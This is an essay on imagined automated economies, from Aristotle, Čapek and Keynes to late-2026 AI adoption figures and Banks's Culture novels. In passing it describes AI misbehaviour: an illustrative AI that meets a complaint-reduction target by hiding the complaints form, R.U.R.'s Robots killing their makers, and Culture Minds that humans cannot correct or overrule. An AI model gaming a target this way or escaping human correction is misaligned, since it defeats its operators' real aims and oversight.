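# Utopian and dystopian futures with automated economies, and their use in debates about AI

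## Automated economies in utopian and dystopian thought

In an automated economy, machines do all or nearly all the work of production, including its management. No country has one, but philosophers, playwrights, economists and novelists have imagined them for more than two thousand years. People who argue about where artificial intelligence (AI) leads now use these imagined societies as examples.

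Utopian and dystopian societies often have the same machines but differ in who controls them and what the machines aim at. In a town of either kind, machines might grow the food, build the houses, drive the trucks and decide how much of everything to make. In the utopian version, residents take what they need from the stores and spend their days on friends, sport, music or nothing much. In the dystopian version, a few families own the machines and no longer need their neighbours' labour, so the neighbours have lost their wages and live on whatever the owners choose to give them.

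### Terms

In an automated economy, machines manage and maintain production as well as doing the physical work, at every stage from mining to sales. A car plant full of welding robots falls well short of this, because people still order the steel, repair the robots and choose which cars to build.

Post-scarcity is a condition in which ordinary material goods are so cheap to make that nobody has to go without them or work for them. Water from a public drinking fountain is already close to this, since nobody has to earn it or limit how much they drink. Some things, such as a house on a particular beach, would stay scarce whatever machines could do. Automation also does not guarantee post-scarcity, because goods could still be expensive in a country where machines did all the work but energy or land was in short supply.

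A utopia is an imagined society that its author presents as far better than ours, though readers may disagree. The usual example in debates about AI is the Culture, the spacefaring, moneyless civilisation of humans and AIs in Iain M. Banks's novels. A dystopia is an imagined society in which people survive but live badly, like the people in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), who live in underground cells and depend on one vast machine.

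Human extinction differs from dystopia, in which people are still alive and may one day change things. Avin (2024) makes the same distinction in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of ways to study where AI might lead. At the dystopian end, Avin describes a ruthless few with robot armies and personally tailored propaganda. Avin ranks as "worse still" a machine whose relentless pursuit of some goal leaves the planet uninhabitable. The distinction matters in practice because a safeguard against one outcome may do little about the other. For example, spreading the ownership of machines more widely would weaken a small ruling class but would not stop a machine that nobody controls.

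Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligent system would plan better than the best generals, diagnose better than the best doctors, and outperform the best people in nearly every other profession. The U.S. Census Bureau now uses the term much more broadly. Since 19 October 2026, as Willison (2026) noted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, its business survey has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", meaning what earlier rounds called AI. An executive order required the change. In that usage, which is not the one meant here, a shop that writes its adverts with a chatbot uses super intelligence.

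Alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct match what its makers, or people in general, would want. If a railway company tells an AI to reduce complaints and the AI hides the complaints form, it has met the target without doing what the company wanted, which is a small failure of alignment. The definition leaves open whose wishes count. An AI could serve its owners faithfully and still serve everyone else badly, so alignment with the makers alone does not rule out a dystopia.

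### From self-working tools to the fifteen-hour week

The idea of an automated economy first appears as an aside in an argument about slavery in Aristotle's *Politics*, written around 350 BCE. Aristotle was explaining what a household needs. He divided tools into lifeless ones, such as a ship's rudder, and living ones, such as the look-out man, and he counted slaves among the living tools. But if every tool could do its own work, he wrote, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", and if shuttles wove cloth and plectrums played the lyre with no hand to guide them, then "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves".

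Aristotle wrote that if tools could work by themselves, masters would no longer need slaves. The surrounding chapters make it hard to read this as an early dream of liberation. He took his examples of self-working tools from myth, and he went straight on to argue that some people are slaves by nature and that slavery is right for them. He also did not say what would happen to the slaves once they were no longer needed, and they might go free or be treated as surplus.

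Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920) brought the word "robot" into English, and Čapek credited his brother Josef with inventing it. The Robots are workers that a factory makes from artificial living matter. In the 1923 English version, the managers say that a Robot costs $150, replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. Busman, the business manager, expects the cost of everything to fall to a tenth within five years. Alquist, the builder, objects that every worker in the world will be unemployed. Domin, the general manager, agrees, but says that in ten years goods will be "practically without price", poverty will be gone and everybody will live only to perfect himself.

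Domin does not say who will feed the unemployed in the years before bread becomes free, and even bread at two cents a pound is no use to a person with no wage. Čapek opens the second act exactly ten years later, when the paradise is due. By then American workmen have revolted and smashed Robots, other people have armed the Robots against them, and governments have used Robots as soldiers in one war after another. Births have stopped. Dr Gall, the factory's physiologist, explains that "people are becoming superfluous". Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more Robots for their armies, and nobody dares to demand a halt because having the work done is so convenient.

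The Robots' own uprising comes later and has a separate cause. Gall had secretly altered their make-up because Helena, Domin's wife, wanted them to be more like people. They kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he is a worker, and the only hope at the end is a pair of Robots who have become human enough to love. The play therefore contains a promised utopia, a dystopia and the near-extinction of humanity. People cause the wars and the lost jobs by buying and selling obedient machines, but the massacre happens because the machines have stopped obeying. Čapek's characters argue over who is to blame while the Robots surround the house. Alquist blames the shareholders' dividends. Domin says he never cared about dividends and wanted to make mankind "an aristocracy nourished by millions of mechanical slaves", as in Aristotle's household but with every human as a master.

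Ten years after Čapek wrote the play, the British economist John Maynard Keynes, like Domin, imagined a future of abundance, though one without Robots, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He was writing during a slump and wanted readers to look beyond it. He estimated that the average person's standard of living had hardly changed for nearly four thousand years before 1700, and that technical invention and the accumulation of capital had since raised it about fourfold in Europe and the United States. Capital growing at 2% a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was rising by more than 1% a year. He therefore predicted that people in the "progressive countries" would live between four and eight times as well in a hundred years. Fourfold and eightfold rises over a century require annual growth of only 1.4% and 2.1%, respectively.

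Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he expected it to be temporary. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which come from the desire to be above one's neighbours and may have no limit. His bolder claim was that the absolute needs could be met within a century if there were no major wars and no great rise in population, which would end the struggle for subsistence.

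Keynes viewed the prospect of widespread leisure with some dread. People whose instincts had formed around work might suffer a general "nervous breakdown", and he thought most of the idle rich of his day had failed disastrously to solve the problem of leisure. He proposed the fifteen-hour week as a way to share out the work that remained, though readers often take it as his estimate of how much labour production would still need. He thought everybody would need some work to be content, and that three hours a day would be enough for most people.

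The century covered by Keynes's forecast ends in 2030. A commentary from Project Syndicate, a publisher of opinion articles, found that developed countries had become about as rich as he expected, but people in work still averaged 40 hours a week, and hours had not fallen since the early 1980s. It also found that holidays had grown longer and jobs less physically demanding. The economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, thinks Keynes's essay is still worth revisiting now that AI threatens jobs. Keynes's own distinction suggests one possible reason he was wrong about leisure, which is that if relative wants rise with the general level of wealth, people will go on working to keep up. Another possible reason is that his figures were averages, and an average can rise eightfold without everyone becoming eight times as rich. Keynes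 came close on output but was badly wrong about how people would live, which is a reason for caution about arguments that infer what life will be like directly from what machines can produce.

After the Second World War, the theme moved largely into popular fiction. *The Jetsons* showed a life of push-button comfort, and Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) described a society in which most people were idle and unneeded. Other examples include Isaac Asimov's robot stories and, from 1987, Banks's Culture novels.

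### Imagined societies as reference points

Both sides of an argument can judge a proposal by comparing it to a familiar society of this kind. Suppose a government plans to tax automated firms and pay every adult an equal income from the proceeds. A supporter calls it a step towards the Culture, while a critic says it will end in *Player Piano*. These comparisons don't prove anything, but they help the two sides quickly see where they disagree. Both expect the money to arrive, so they can argue about whether people who have money and no role can live well, instead of about tax rates.

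Naming a story is convenient, but it brings in all the story's assumptions, including those the speaker has forgotten. The stock of stories is also lopsided. In Liu, Palmer and Erkers's *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026), an interview with two science fiction writers, the novelist and historian Ada Palmer observes that people in a crisis turn to past ages and imagined futures for help in understanding their own time. She adds that much of what they find is empire, because an empire in which a few characters hold all the power is much easier to write about than a republic with dozens of interlocking offices. Avin points to a similar pressure, since authors have to entertain to make a living, and worries that the best-known extremes take up attention that the many futures between them deserve.

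Imagined futures can also help people judge how far automation has progressed. On 5 December 2026, Wilkins reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that AI was cutting into only a few industries, and concluded that "a fully automated techno-feudal dystopia is still a long way off". The same evidence implies that a fully automated utopia is just as far away.

### How automated the economy is in late 2026

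Census Bureau figures reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) on 4 December show that 25.0% of American business establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. The share was 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Adoption is higher than firms predicted six months ago. Among firms with 250 or more employees, it had reached 40.7% by October, on Willison's calculation. Other estimates are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.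 Estimates also depend on whom a survey asks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work.

None of these figures measures the share of work that machines do. The Census survey counts a firm as a user if it used AI in any part of the business during the previous two weeks, and most use is still narrow. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Census Bureau researchers found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, but they expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. *AI and Employment*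 (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, in which 95.7% of American firms reported that AI had not changed their headcount in the previous six months. The rest split almost evenly between more staff and fewer.

Job losses are visible but small so far. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Lichtenberg reported. That total probably understates the effect because it excludes hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when someone leaves. In June the bank used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. Meanwhile, building data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished. Goldman regards the larger wave of layoffs as delayed,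 according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). Even if the bank's projection in Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) proved correct, ten in eleven workers would not lose their jobs to AI.

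## How the Culture works in Iain M. Banks's novels

In the Culture, machines do all the work that anyone would mind doing. Iain M. Banks wrote about this society in ten books published between 1987 and 2012, most of which follow spies, soldiers and doubters at its edges. He told io9, a science fiction website, that nearly all of the Culture's business is "boringly peaceful" and that the violent parts make better stories.

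Banks's essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) gives the fullest account of ordinary life in the Culture. His friend Ken MacLeod posted it to an internet discussion group that August. Banks begins by reminding readers that the Culture doesn't exist, then mixes invented details with arguments he believed about real societies, such as that planning can work better than markets.

The Culture has about thirty trillion people spread thinly across the galaxy. It began about nine thousand years ago as a federation of seven or eight human-like species, none of them from Earth. Its citizens include humans, drones and Minds. Banks describes drones in *In conversation with David Conyers* (2011) as floating robots, generally a little cleverer than humans and with equal rights. Minds are far cleverer than either, and they run the ships and habitats.

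### Who does the work

Banks wanted a society that exploits nobody, including machines. He assumes that engineers can automate any job with machines "well below the level of potential consciousness". A computer that runs a whole factory would impress us, but the Culture's AIs would see it as a glorified calculator. Banks considers it no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a tree whose fruit someone later eats.

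In *R.U.R.*, the Robots do all the work and rebel after Dr Gall makes them more like people. The Culture avoids this danger by leaving labour such as digging and welding to unthinking machines, which feel nothing and so have no grievance. Any machine that could have a grievance is a citizen and can refuse the work.

Some production still needs intelligent supervision, which people and drones take on because the work is light and interesting. The Culture can also adjust how much supervision is needed. If many people on a habitat would enjoy running a shipyard, its designers can leave them some decisions to make. Banks thought this was important because people hate feeling useless as well as exploited.

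In an interview with Jude Roberts (2014), Banks suggested checking whether a comfortable society lives off other people's labour by looking for the people who do its work. The characters in a novel about university life may never worry about money, but other people in the same economy grow their food and clean their rooms. In the Culture, a visitor looking for the "downtrodden masses" would find only unfeeling machines.

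Banks's account of the Culture's economy depends on the assumption that no necessary job requires a conscious worker. He states this without arguing for it, and it would be hard to check because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. If it were false, the Culture would need volunteers for the jobs that required consciousness, or would have to build conscious workers who liked doing them.

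### Energy and living space

Culture ships get their power from the Energy Grid, which lies between universes in Banks's invented cosmology. He called the cosmology fake and admitted he had no idea what the Grid was. In *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, a doctoral thesis on the series, Norman argues that the Culture uses the Grid's limitless energy to build its habitats and so hardly uses natural resources. This contradicts Banks's essay on the Culture, in which the Culture prefers collecting matter to creating it and builds habitats from comets, asteroids and dust.

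Most citizens live on Orbitals, which are rings about three million kilometres across and usually at least a thousand kilometres wide, with land and sea on the inner surface and high walls to hold in the air. Each one orbits a star and spins about once a day, which produces day and night and a force that feels like gravity. (Banks rounded his figures. A ring that turned once every 24 hours would need to be about 3.7 million kilometres across to match Earth's gravity.) The surface looks rural because factories are inside hollow mountains and fast transport runs along the underside.

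Banks preferred rings to planets because rings use matter more efficiently. People live on a planet's surface, and nearly all of its mass is out of their reach. By Banks's figures, the mass of one Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times the Earth's surface area and room for up to 50 billion people.

1,500 Orbitals × 50 billion people = 75 trillion people

That is two and a half times the Culture's population. Its thirty trillion people would fit on 600 full Orbitals, which would take two-fifths of the Earth's mass to build. Even a full Orbital would be less than half as crowded as the Earth. Its fifty billion people would share twenty Earths' worth of surface, or 2.5 billion per Earth, compared with the six billion that Banks gave as the Earth's population.

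The figures are consistent. A strip a thousand kilometres wide and ten million kilometres long has about twenty times the Earth's area. Spreading a 1,500th of the Earth's mass over it gives about 400 tonnes per square metre, equivalent to a layer of rock roughly 150 metres thick, compared with about 12 million tonnes beneath each square metre of the Earth's surface. Banks added that the Culture would never break up a planet for building material, because the loose debris around an average star is almost always enough for at least one Orbital.

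The calculation shows that a shortage of matter need not limit living space, but it doesn't show that anyone could build an Orbital. The rim would move at more than 100 kilometres a second, and Banks accepted that atomic bonds might be too weak to hold such a structure together.

### Goods without money

Everyone in the Culture has a terminal, a device for asking the Minds questions and ordering things, according to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*. Nothing has a price, and there is no private property. People in the Culture say that money is a sign of poverty. In an interview that Norman quotes, Banks explained this by comparing a cheque book to a ration book. Money limits how much each person can take, so people who have enough of everything don't need it.

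Some things stay scarce even in the Culture. In *Look to Windward* (2000), there aren't enough seats for a famous composer's concert on an Orbital. The blog post *Dear Iain Banks 2* (2024) points out that the inhabitants spontaneously reinvent money to trade for seats, and lists force, connections and tradition as the other ways to ration scarce things. The episode suggests that the Culture does without money only because nearly everything is plentiful.

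Banks also believed that a planned economy could be both more productive and more moral than a market one, though he knew this view was unfashionable. He compared the market to evolution, which tries everything and keeps what works. In his view, this makes a market inventive but blind. It treats unsold bricks and a hungry family alike as unused resources, although only the family suffers. He argued that planners can look further ahead and direct people's inventiveness towards goals that everyone has agreed on. He thought it was vital for ordinary citizens to be constantly involved in choosing the goals and drawing up the plans, and that real planned economies had always lacked this involvement.

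A common objection is that planners also lack information. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that prices bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people, such as who has spare land or who would switch from butter to oil, and that no central office could collect it all. Banks doesn't answer this objection in the essay, but the novels offer a kind of answer. A Mind can talk to millions of people at once and make almost anything they ask for, so it doesn't need prices to find out what they want. That answer doesn't apply to planners less capable than a Mind. Banks's point about what markets ignore is stronger because it doesn't depend on Minds.

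### Rules without laws

The Culture has no laws and relies on manners instead. People who behave badly stop being invited to parties or find sarcastic articles about themselves on the information network. Theft has little point because everyone can have what they want. The worst offence is murder, which means causing irreversible brain death or, for an AI, the total loss of its personality. A murderer is offered treatment and assigned a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for the rest of their life to make sure they never kill again.

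People who crave power usually end up playing elaborate games, often in virtual reality. They can also leave for a civilisation that suits them better, but they lose access to the Culture's technology, and the Culture makes sure they don't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals. An AI with similar problems can choose to be redesigned, take a more limited role or go into exile.

The Culture makes political decisions by referendum. Anyone can propose a vote on any issue at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. On local matters, only those who can reasonably claim that the result would affect them can vote. If the residents of a valley wanted more parkland, they would argue about it on the network and then vote. The supervising machine, often a Mind, would usually carry out the decision, with a few humans taking turns as go-betweens. The Culture also voted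 on whether to go to war with the Idirans, a religious empire. Ships and habitats decided separately, and the minority who opposed the war declared themselves neutral and split away.

The Culture has few strict rules, but one is that the more a person wants power, the less they should have. Banks wrote that the levers of power there are widely distributed and very short, so an ambitious politician has little to seize. The rule is harder to apply to Minds, who have great power whether they want it or not because everyone depends on the ships and habitats they run. Voting counts for less on a ship, though Banks wrote that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when passengers suggest a detour to watch a supernova. Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, describes the Culture as a civilisation based on anarchist principles in which intelligent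 machines handle most community affairs, and argues that existing anarchist thought has not caught up with the questions this raises.

The Culture has no prices or politicians to show when something is wrong, so Banks built two other signals into people's bodies. Citizens can change sex over about a year. If life were better for one sex, more and more people would switch to it, and the imbalance would reveal the inequality. Citizens also have glands that release drugs on demand, with no side effects or addiction. If most people chose to spend most of their time intoxicated, it would be obvious that ordinary life needed improving. In both cases, uncoordinated private choices reveal a public problem, as prices do in a market.

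### The Minds

A Mind is to its ship what a brain is to a body. The largest ships, called General Systems Vehicles, are kilometres long and have millions of inhabitants. Each contains all the Culture's knowledge and can do anything the Culture can do elsewhere, so the civilisation could survive losing almost any part of itself. On an Orbital, the controlling AI is often a Mind. It usually occupies the Hub, a station at the centre of the ring, and helps run transport, factories, maintenance and communications.

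The ships don't need crews. Banks described the humans on board as somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites", but he told Conyers that they also give the Minds a reason to live and something to do. He thought a human captain giving orders to a ship's Mind would be as ridiculous as a flea bossing a human about.

For almost all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed new AIs. They work within broad limits, making each one want to live, experience things and understand them, and enjoy its own existence and thoughts. None of these traits concerns human welfare, but the Minds in the novels are mostly kind to their human citizens and protect them.

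Privacy depends largely on the Minds' restraint, since they could learn almost anything about a citizen. Citizens can tell a Mind to stop listening, and it appears to comply. Minds could also read people's thoughts, but they have a strong taboo against it and shun any Mind that does. Information in the public systems is free to everyone, but whatever a Mind holds in its own memory is private, and citizens have no way to discover it.

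### Contact and Special Circumstances

Contact is the part of the Culture that finds, studies and deals with other civilisations. Special Circumstances is its secret service, which handles the spying, blackmail and other dirty work. Banks first came up with the Culture in the 1970s because he wanted a brilliant soldier called Zakalwe, the main character of *Use of Weapons*, to fight for the good side. He needed a good society that would be willing to employ such a man.

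Contact also meets a psychological need. In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks wrote that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within itself was "the urge not to feel useless". Very few citizens work for Contact, but its good works let the others feel useful vicariously.

Banks wanted the Culture to be able to prove, using statistics, that its interference generally does good. In *Look to Windward*, an intervention goes wrong and leads to a civil war among the Chelgrians. Roberts asked whether this showed the statistical approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks replied that nobody gets it right every time, and that the failure is added to the statistics and makes later interventions more cautious.

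His reply assumes that the people and Minds who keep the statistics are honest, which ordinary citizens would find hard to check. In *The Player of Games*, Special Circumstances manipulates Gurgeh, a champion player, into competing in the game on which the brutal Empire of Azad bases its whole system of power. Special Circumstances had hidden the empire's existence from most of the Culture, as Norman notes, so those citizens couldn't call a referendum on it.

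### What the Culture depends on

The Culture depends on abundant resources, well-behaved people, benevolent Minds and a successful break from earlier rulers. Banks largely assumes the resources, apart from his calculation about living space. He also assumes that people behave well, with "no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry". He doubted that humans could live like this without changing their genes. He told Roberts that any society, even one of hunter-gatherers, could try to run itself for everyone's benefit with whatever it had, but that humans almost never seriously try. On this view, automation alone would not produce a Culture on Earth.

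Banks gave some reasons for expecting the Minds to be benevolent. He accepted that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with humans, but thought that good software design could help and that AIs might well agree to further their makers' aims. He also argued that an AI would not want to fill the universe with copies of itself, because a universe where everything was the same would be boring.

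However, only an AI that enjoys novelty would be bored. A machine that wanted nothing but more copies of itself would have no reason to stop. Banks accepted that such machines appear in the galaxy from time to time, probably by accident, and expected wiser AIs to deal with them. His argument gives some reason to think that curious AIs would leave room for others, but he simply assumes that the Culture's first AIs were curious and friendly, which means that somebody had solved the alignment problem before the novels begin. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, an online essay, argues that the values of those founding Minds have been locked in ever since, so nobody can now change them.

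Banks argues in most detail that space habitats could break away from their earlier rulers. A state or company can surround a rebellious town on a planet and starve it out. A habitat in space has to be nearly self-sufficient and may be able to move away, so a siege works much less well. An attacker could easily destroy the habitat, but would then lose whatever it contributed to the economy. Killing rebels also tends to create more of them, except under exceptionally repressive governments. Banks suggests that a government that executed a hundred rebels might face two or three hundred by the end of the day.

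Banks thought life in space would also encourage sharing, since everyone on board relies on the same air and machinery. He summed up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without", meaning cooperation inside each habitat and loose relations between them. He expected this to happen in the long run whatever society the settlers came from. But the same dependence could help a tyrant, because whoever controls the air supply can threaten everyone on board.

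The argument about sieges also looks weaker once the economy is automated, because a ruler whose machines can quickly build a replacement loses little by destroying a rebellious habitat. The Culture's founders developed AI at around the same time as they moved into space, so this objection is relevant to the Culture's own history.

Banks called the Culture's founding "the most vulnerable point" in its history, when it is easiest to argue that things could have turned out quite differently. He assumed that the rulers had won such struggles before, but he thought the opportunity would keep returning and the rebels needed to win only once.

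This is true if the rebels' chances stay the same. If every uprising has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and it approaches certainty as the attempts continue. But rulers may learn from each uprising. If the chance of success halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that at least one uprising succeeds stays below 19%, however many there are. Banks's conclusion also requires the rebels' victory to be permanent and the rulers' victories to be temporary.

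Banks never wrote the story of how the rebels won. He told Roberts that he had not worked out the Culture's early history, and he told Conyers that the Culture was "more of a symbol, not a blueprint".

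## Whether the Culture would be a good place to live

When CNN asked Banks whether he would like to live in the Culture, he answered "Good grief yes" and called it his "secular heaven", in an interview that The New Atlantis quotes. His critics mostly accept that its citizens are healthy, rich and safe, but object that they don't run their own society, that nothing in it is serious, that it pushes its values on its neighbours, or that it leaves people with nothing worth doing. Some of these faults come from details Banks could have written differently, but others would appear in any society whose machines did everything better than people.

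### Who is in control

The most thorough criticism of humans' position in the Culture is *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, by a blogger who enjoys "oppositional reading", or deliberately interpreting a novel against its obvious meaning. Most of the books follow members of the Culture, who think well of it, so the blogger discounts their praise unless events in the story confirm it.

On this reading, the citizens look suspiciously alike. Gurgeh, the champion in *The Player of Games*, is considered odd because he is competitive and not much interested in other people, yet he shares nearly all the Culture's values and would pass unnoticed on Earth. The Culture seems to have no sociopaths, since it recruits an outsider when it needs one, and even its cults are tame. A population that large should contain more extreme people than ours does. (The blogger says it is five orders of magnitude larger,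 but thirty trillion is only about 4,000 times the Earth's present population.) The blogger concludes that the Minds have shaped the citizens' characters, possibly through propaganda but more probably through their genes.

The birth rate is better evidence. In a society that supplies whatever people ask for, a fanatic could raise many clones and teach them to do the same. A group of a thousand that doubled every thirty years would reach thirty trillion in about 1,050 years, and the Culture is nine thousand years old. No such group has taken over, so something must be stopping them.

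Banks described rules that could stop a clone army without any secret programme. By convention each person has one child. Depriving a child of education counts as mistreatment, and people close to the family may then supervise the child's upbringing, usually with a Mind's help and after a small local vote. Banks also told *Wired* in 1996 that people in the Culture had altered their genetic inheritance to make themselves "relatively sane and rational". The blogger is therefore right that somebody designed the citizens' temperament, but the novels give little reason to think anyone hid it from them.

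The citizens are also less uniform than the blogger suggests. One reader replied that in *Look to Windward* two groups argue for centuries over a huge cable-car system. The split over the Idiran War was much more serious. The Peace faction, which refused to fight, still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals, and many of its people never rejoined the rest of the Culture. The blogger's evidence also needs checking against the novels. When a reader couldn't find a ship that the essay mentioned, the blogger admitted that an AI had made it up in a reminder of the plot of *Excession*, and deleted the line.

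Marain, the language the Minds invented for the Culture, is harder to explain away. In *The Player of Games*, a drone notices Gurgeh's personality changing as he speaks the language of Azad every day. He starts to play the empire's great game in the Culture's style, with authority spread across the board, only after some time speaking Marain again. Banks told Roberts (2014) that Marain was an attempt at a language free from cultural bias that would also encourage clear and even humane thinking, "so not really culturally neutral at all, then". Every language and every school influences how people think, but the Minds are far cleverer than the people they influence, whose approval is most of the evidence that the Minds rule well. Alan Jacobs, the professor of English who wrote the essay in The New Atlantis, notices that the Minds often misjudge foreigners. He infers that they are good at managing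 people who speak their language and use their drugs, but much less good at managing anyone else.

The blogger's most serious charge is value lock-in. Intelligence alone can't explain why the Minds are kind, because the novels contain other superintelligences that don't share their values. In *Excession*, Minds occasionally drift so far that the others destroy them, which suggests that the Minds haven't fully solved alignment either and keep order by watching each other and using force. The blogger thinks the Culture is still run on the founding Minds' values. One sign is that it refuses to Sublime, or leave the material universe, although other civilisations at its level do. Banks gave Roberts a different reason, that the Culture considers Subliming selfish while it can still do some good here. That would explain the decision, but an outsider could not tell whether the citizens keep agreeing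 to it or have no means of changing it.

Some commenters on the essay agreed that the Culture locks in its values, but defended it for doing so. One pointed out that every free society has to protect some of its values, because a society that lets a cult arm itself to exterminate everyone else won't stay free for long. Even "live and let live" is a value many people reject. This is a good defence of having some fixed rules, but it doesn't settle who should be able to revise them. Humans in the Culture can't change a Mind the way a country's citizens can amend its constitution.

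The same commenter argued that a Culture run by humans would have lost the Idiran War, comparing it to a chess game against Garry Kasparov with your life at stake, in which you would do better to let Stockfish, a chess program, choose the moves. The comparison is fair but incomplete. Stockfish doesn't determine whether you play Kasparov or what counts as winning, while the Minds had votes on whether to fight and great influence over how everyone else saw the question.

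Other commenters took up the blogger's comparison of humans to pets. A loved dog has comfort, kindness and medical care that it could never have invented, but almost no control over its life. Unlike a dog, a citizen of the Culture can vote, argue and leave, but those rights depend on the Minds' goodwill, and the Minds are lenient with one another. When a ship in *Excession* breaks the taboo on reading people's thoughts, the other Minds give it an obscene nickname but don't stop it.

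The Culture's designed temperaments and language are peculiar to it, but any society would depend on machines it cannot check if it let them manage production and nobody could follow their reasoning. John C. Wright's *Golden Age* novels show the same dependence in a society with nearly opposite values. Its superintelligent machines protect property and each person's freedom over their own mind and body. They will not stop a citizen from removing their own capacity for pity, and a person who can't pay for food may starve.

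### Whether anything is serious

Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, comes from a species with no part in the Idiran War. He fights for the Idirans anyway, although he knows they are religious fanatics. He tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines", and calls her people "an evolutionary dead end".

In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath thinks Horza's complaint about the machines reflects a more basic objection to the Culture. Horza wants a culture that can give life a deeper meaning, but the Culture makes a joke of everything, even naming a warship *What Are the Civilian Applications?* Heath says the Culture lacks what Charles Taylor calls "strong evaluation", which the Idirans have. People who evaluate strongly judge some of their desires to be worthier than others, rather than comparing only how strong they are.

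Heath's explanation begins with how cultures compete. For most of history, a culture spread because it supported institutions that worked. Roman culture lasted because people admired and copied the empire it had sustained. Societies under constant threat prized courage, and industrial ones prized punctuality. In the past century, nearly every country has settled on a market economy and a bureaucratic state, so supporting better institutions no longer gives a culture an advantage. Its success now depends only on how good it is at spreading. In the same way, a chain letter can survive without benefiting anyone, as long as enough readers copy it.

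Heath argues that if this goes on for a few hundred more years, until technology has dealt with scarcity, crime and every other problem that cultures used to handle, the most contagious culture will be the one left. He thinks this is what Banks imagined. The Culture attracts people with parties, sex and drugs, and spreads to new planets through Contact. Heath concludes that "it exists only to reproduce itself" and compares it to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet.

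The novels offer him some support. In *Use of Weapons*, a politician called Beychae says of the Culture, "They want other people to be like them". A passage from *Consider Phlebas*, quoted in the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons, compares the Culture's growth to a cancer with no "off" switch. But Banks wrote that Contact tries to help other civilisations develop their own potential without turning them into miniature Cultures, and that the Culture doesn't generally encourage immigration because it looks like disguised colonialism. In *Trying to defeat the Culture* (2018), a MetaFilter discussion of Heath's essay, a reader similarly replied that Special Circumstances intervenes to reduce suffering, and that the Culture would grow without it.

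Heath could answer that the agents sincerely believe this and still spread the Culture. That would explain why the Culture spreads, but not what it is for. Handwashing before surgery also spread from hospital to hospital, and its purpose is to prevent infection. If people adopt a way of life because they enjoy it, that counts slightly in its favour, unless someone has tampered with their tastes.

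The Idiran war is also hard to reconcile with his theory, because a culture that survived on charm alone would have lost the war. The Idirans expected such a soft society to give up quickly, but it retreated, moved its people out of reach, converted its industry to war production and won.

The Idirans' seriousness also did harm. Heath reports 851.4 billion casualties, and he attributes the war's scale to each side threatening the beliefs that gave the other side's lives a purpose. Horza's complaint would be stronger if he could point to a society that was both serious and humane, but Banks rarely gives the Culture's critics one. Boucher and McAvan (2026) observe in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that characters such as Horza defeat themselves through the ruthless things they do for their beliefs, which leaves everyday life in the Culture as the only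 benign choice. Banks said he had tried hard in *Consider Phlebas* to make the Culture look like the villain at first, but he admitted that his later books probably endorsed it too much.

Heath's point about contagion depends on there being several competing cultures, so it would not apply to an automated society with no rivals. The worry that people whose needs are all met will take nothing seriously applies much more widely.

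### Liberal, anarchist or communist

Readers on the left usually claim the Culture as their own. Blood Knife, an online magazine, calls it "anarcho-communist", and Banks told Roberts that it was "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, compares the Culture with six features of communism that the political theorist Bertell Ollman collected from Marx's scattered remarks. The Culture has five of them. Nobody has to stick to one occupation, there is no private property, people have mastered nature, no state coerces them, and divisions such as class and race have disappeared. The sixth is that people act mainly with and for others, which the Culture lacks because Damnjanović finds it extremely individualistic. Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism 1* objects instead that much of Marx can't apply to a society where labour means so little.

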